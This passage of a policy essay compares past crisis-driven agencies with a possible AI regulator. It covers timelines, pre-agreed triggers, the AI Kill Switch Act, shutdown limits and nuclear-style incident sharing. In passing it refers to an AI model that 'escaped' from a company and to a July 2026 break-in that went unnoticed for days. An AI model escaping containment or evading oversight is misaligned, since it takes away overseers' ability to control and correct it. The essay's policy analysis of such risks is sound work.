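Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are also pessimistic about ordinary politics in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, the Chatham House report on AI crises. The United States and China each want an advantage over the other, international bodies have little power to enforce rules, and companies know far more about their models than governments do. A crisis can weaken these obstacles by making inaction more damaging and letting officials bypass people who would normally block a decision.

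Wilkinson and colleagues studied three crises that drew different kinds of response:

| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | COVID-19 pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Banks failed in all major economies | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | At least 7 million deaths |
| Cause | Fairly well understood | A known software flaw | Disputed |
| Existing bodies | Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 | Britain's new cyber center, but no international authority | World Health Organization, without enforcement powers |
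| Lasting result | Financial Stability Board and stricter bank capital rules | Stronger national cyber response, few international changes | Little lasting international machinery |

They conclude that responses work best when governments can use existing institutions, technical experts and monitoring systems. In 2008 the central banks had staff and emergency powers, and the governments of every major economy wanted to stop the panic. During the WannaCry attack, which locked computers for ransom, British officials relied on the cyber center's expertise and on informal contacts with companies. But the response also depended on luck, because an independent researcher stopped the attack from spreading by buying a web domain.

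However, an existing institution helps only if it has usable powers and governments trust it. The World Health Organization had existed for more than 70 years when COVID-19 arrived, but that did not guarantee an effective response. Many of the financial regulators that fought the 2008 crisis had failed to prevent it, which suggests that existing bodies may be better at responding quickly than at noticing new dangers. One weakness of the new financial rules was that poorer countries had little say in writing them.

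Wilkinson and colleagues expect the best results from a crisis that has a clear cause, harms all the major powers and falls within an established field of expertise. The Hugging Face break-in had a fairly clear cause, but it directly harmed only one company. By their criteria, it was more likely to change American policy than to produce an international agreement.

### A timeline for a new AI agency

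The eleven agencies compared earlier give a rough idea of how long a new AI agency might take to start up. Suppose that it developed at their median speed, counting from July 21, 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the best models went from beating its weakly defended network to beating its hardest one between April and December 2026. In the table, this eight-month improvement is one step of AI progress.

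| Milestone | Time after the warning | Date | Steps of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal creation (median) | 9 months | April 2027 | About 1 |
| Start of main work (median) | 17 months | December 2027 | About 2 |
| Start of main work (slowest, the Financial Stability Oversight Council) | 58 months | May 2031 | About 7 |
| Reasonably sound management, ten years after a median start | 137 months | December 2037 | About 17 |

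The ten years in the last row come from the offshore safety bureau, which took about a decade to fix its management, and the Department of Homeland Security, which took as long to get a clean audit opinion. The calculation assumes that AI progress continues at the same pace and that hacking ability is a fair guide to other abilities. AI would advance about four steps before the median agency started work if each step took four months, but only one if each took 16 months. The later rows extend too far into the future to be used as forecasts.

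Existing AI bodies have been both faster and slower than the median. Britain published its first model tests 13 months after announcing its taskforce. The European Union took about five years from proposing its AI Act to being able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that hiring scarce experts, arranging secure tests and designing lawful powers takes years, so governments that wait until the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Leicht warns in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy* that a shock may come too late for governments to build the capacity they need. The median time past agencies took to start work is shorter than Winter and Bullock's "years" suggests, but it is much easier for an agency to start work than to do it well.

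A delay matters more if the agency's rules list the dangerous abilities of 2026 models, because those rules could be obsolete before the agency opens. It matters less if inspectors check how companies test and contain their newest models, since inspection powers can remain useful as the models change. The audit board already works this way, inspecting new audits each year.

The wait for a law could be a bigger problem than the wait for the agency to open. After Deepwater Horizon, Americans again favored energy production over environmental protection within 11 months. A law passed in the median time of nine months would have come only just before that change in opinion. Drafting the law in advance could shorten this stage, but the agency would still need to hire people. The airport screening agency, the audit board and the consumer bureau each took 10 to 12 months to begin their main work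 after Congress created them.

### Preparing before the next crisis

Chatham House recommends drafting treaties in advance, with a fixed core and optional parts that governments can fit to the crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down certain refrigerant gases. The United States had led work on a draft that was ready years before other governments would accept it. This is good evidence for writing drafts early, but it is weak evidence that a crisis will get them adopted, because the amendment changed a treaty that already worked, the Montreal Protocol, and did not follow a sudden disaster.

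American cybersecurity law offers closer support. According to an essay by gabsherm, the government carried out about 80 percent of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's 80-plus recommendations over five years. However, the successful proposals in all three of the essay's examples depended on relationships within government, which gave the federal commission an advantage over outside advocates.

Congress already has some draft AI legislation. In June 2026, two House members released the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the 15-page AI Kill Switch Act. It would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model, or customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis, according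 to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

The bill addresses a gap that The Progressive (2026) identified in April. The AI laws of California and New York cover continuing oversight but not emergencies. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, it showed that a company can cut off access to a model it hosts. But a shutdown switch would not disable copies that others had already downloaded or stolen. It also helps only when somebody knows that a model is misbehaving, and in July OpenAI went several days without knowing.

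#### Triggers

A pre-agreed trigger is a condition that automatically brings a rule or power into force. For example, a law could require stronger containment once a model passes a hacking test. Chatham House wants governments to prepare emergency powers of this kind, with limits that courts can enforce. Winter and Bullock favor similar "if-then" rules because such rules let lawmakers postpone strict requirements until the danger appears.

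Bank regulation suggests that automatic triggers can work. After 2008, regulators began scoring the world's largest banks, and any bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, by contrast, must vote on each company it designates, and it has added none since 2014. Automatic rules leave officials less room to delay, although a bank's size is easier to measure than an AI model's danger.

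Fixed thresholds can also become outdated. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. Legislators would then not have to pass a new law for each change, but companies could regularly lobby the agency for a weaker threshold.

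#### Plans and people

Chatham House also proposes joint exercises, emergency contacts between governments, and rapid-response teams of experts from allied countries. Countries already use similar teams for cyberattacks and disease outbreaks. Health officials struggled to reach the FBI during the 2001 anthrax letter attacks, which supports the case for making contacts early.

Some AI policy advocates want organizations to keep a checklist for the first days of a crisis, with tasks assigned for the one to three most likely scenarios, and to revise it twice a year. The evidence for these checklists is mostly anecdotal. The closest example among the historical cases is the UK Health Security Agency's dated record of responsibilities, which proved useful within weeks. A checklist works best when someone has the authority to start using it, and a false alarm could make people reluctant to use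 it again.

The most ambitious proposal is to build agencies now that can grow later. In Winter and Bullock's version, "radical optionality", governments would avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on staff, testing and information. They think this would be worthwhile even if there were a 95 percent chance of wasting the money, because the remaining 5 percent could bring enormous benefits. That argument supports a large budget but does not show which purchases would help.

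The best precedents are NASA, which grew gradually from an existing research agency, and Britain's cyber center. But a standby agency with nothing to do can lose its readiness, as the Financial Stability Oversight Council's dormant designations committee did.

Regular work could prevent this. Toner suggests testing the best models inside each company every three months, whether or not the company plans to release them. These tests would detect danger earlier and give a small agency continual practice. In the longer term, Toner suggests adapting methods from other industries, including mandatory incident reports and "resident examiners", regulators who work inside large banks.

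### The risk of fixing bad rules in place

Some critics consider early action riskier than delay. A commentary in Lawfare argues that lawmakers who hurry will probably get the details wrong, and that their mistakes will obstruct innovation long after the technology has changed. It recommends limiting how long such laws last. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, written during the debate over SB 1047, argued for waiting until AI's catastrophic risks were clearer, so that lawmakers could write a better-targeted bill based on evidence.

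Winter and Bullock accept much of this criticism. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was written to anticipate problems with home taping and became mostly obsolete when personal computers spread. The audit board's early standards are another warning, because some "temporary" ones stayed in force for two decades. Winter and Bullock therefore want to build knowledge and staff before writing strict rules. A critic could answer that a large agency will look for things to regulate, so it is hard to build up staff without also getting strict rules.

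The events of 2026 give each side some support. The AI Kill Switch Act responds to specific incidents, as the advocates of waiting predicted. But in June, when officials thought a model was dangerous, they had no targeted law and used export controls instead. Waiting for better evidence is a stronger policy if officials use the time to prepare.

Expiry dates on an agency's rules could limit the damage from bad ones, and would be safer than an expiry date on the agency. They would force Congress or the regulator to reconsider old requirements without putting the agency's experts out of work.

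### How far the analogies hold

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is an attractive model for AI because it started within a year of the Three Mile Island accident and could examine companies more frankly than a public regulator could. A small number of AI developers could set up something similar. Winter and Bullock want the government to clarify that companies can share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, without breaking antitrust law.

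Sharing accident reports is the nuclear industry practice most likely to transfer to AI. Companies can benefit from learning how a rival's model escaped, just as nuclear utilities benefited from learning about a faulty valve. Candid inspections by competitors would be harder to arrange because AI companies, unlike the utilities of 1979, compete for the same customers and researchers and have valuable secrets to protect.

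The nuclear utilities also believed that one accident could close every plant. AI companies have some reason to fear that restrictions on one company will spread to others, since OpenAI limited a release at the government's request two weeks after the controls on Anthropic's models. But a company may also expect to gain customers when a rival has to withdraw its product. The nuclear institute could also rely on a regulator with the power to close plants, whereas for AI the American government has improvised with export controls.

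#### A few rich companies

Because there are few leading AI companies, an agency could examine each one every year, as the audit board does with the largest audit firms, and would need far fewer people than airport screening does. But the companies employ many of the specialists it would want to hire. If it borrowed staff from them, it would face the same risk of regulatory capture as other technical regulators.

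Wilkinson and colleagues quote an estimate that the largest cloud computing companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, or about $1 million a minute. At that rate, they would spend the US testing center's yearly budget of $10 million in ten minutes. A regulator needs enough money to hire experts and run its own tests, but it does not need to match this investment, because testing a model costs much less than building the data centers behind it. It also needs enough political support to withstand lobbying. The United States has more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, according to gabsherm.

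#### Rivalry with China

Competition with the Soviet Union helped NASA and ARPA because their job was to build things. Competition with China is more likely to hinder an AI regulator, because companies can argue that any delay helps a foreign rival. The audit board and the airport screening agency faced this objection less. An international agency would have even more trouble. Wilkinson and colleagues think China will not accept inspections that give outsiders access to its companies' model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

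Toner told senators in 2024 that the argument from competition was weaker than it seemed, because China was already regulating AI and was far from overtaking the United States. DeepSeek's success a few months later made her second point less convincing. The first still matters, since American rules would not necessarily put American companies at a disadvantage if Chinese companies faced rules too. Rivals can also cooperate against a shared danger, as governments did on nuclear safety after Chernobyl, before the Cold War ended.

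#### Harms that may not repeat

Most safety agencies learn from recurring events. Nuclear engineers could study hundreds of reactor shutdowns, and changes they made at one plant often suited another. AI incidents may have less in common, as the very different dangers of June and July 2026 suggest. Models also change so quickly that one generation's good safety record may be poor evidence of the next one's safety.

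Safeguards could also make the early evidence misleading. Leicht suggests that they may stop amateurs from using AI to cause small harms. The first serious attack might then come from a skilled and well-funded group, with no smaller attacks beforehand to warn the agency.

AI testers can put the same model through a simulated attack many times, changing one condition each time, whereas nuclear inspectors can't cause a series of meltdowns to study them. Repeated tests could give an AI agency the quick feedback that many older regulators lacked, but only about dangers that its staff had thought to test for.
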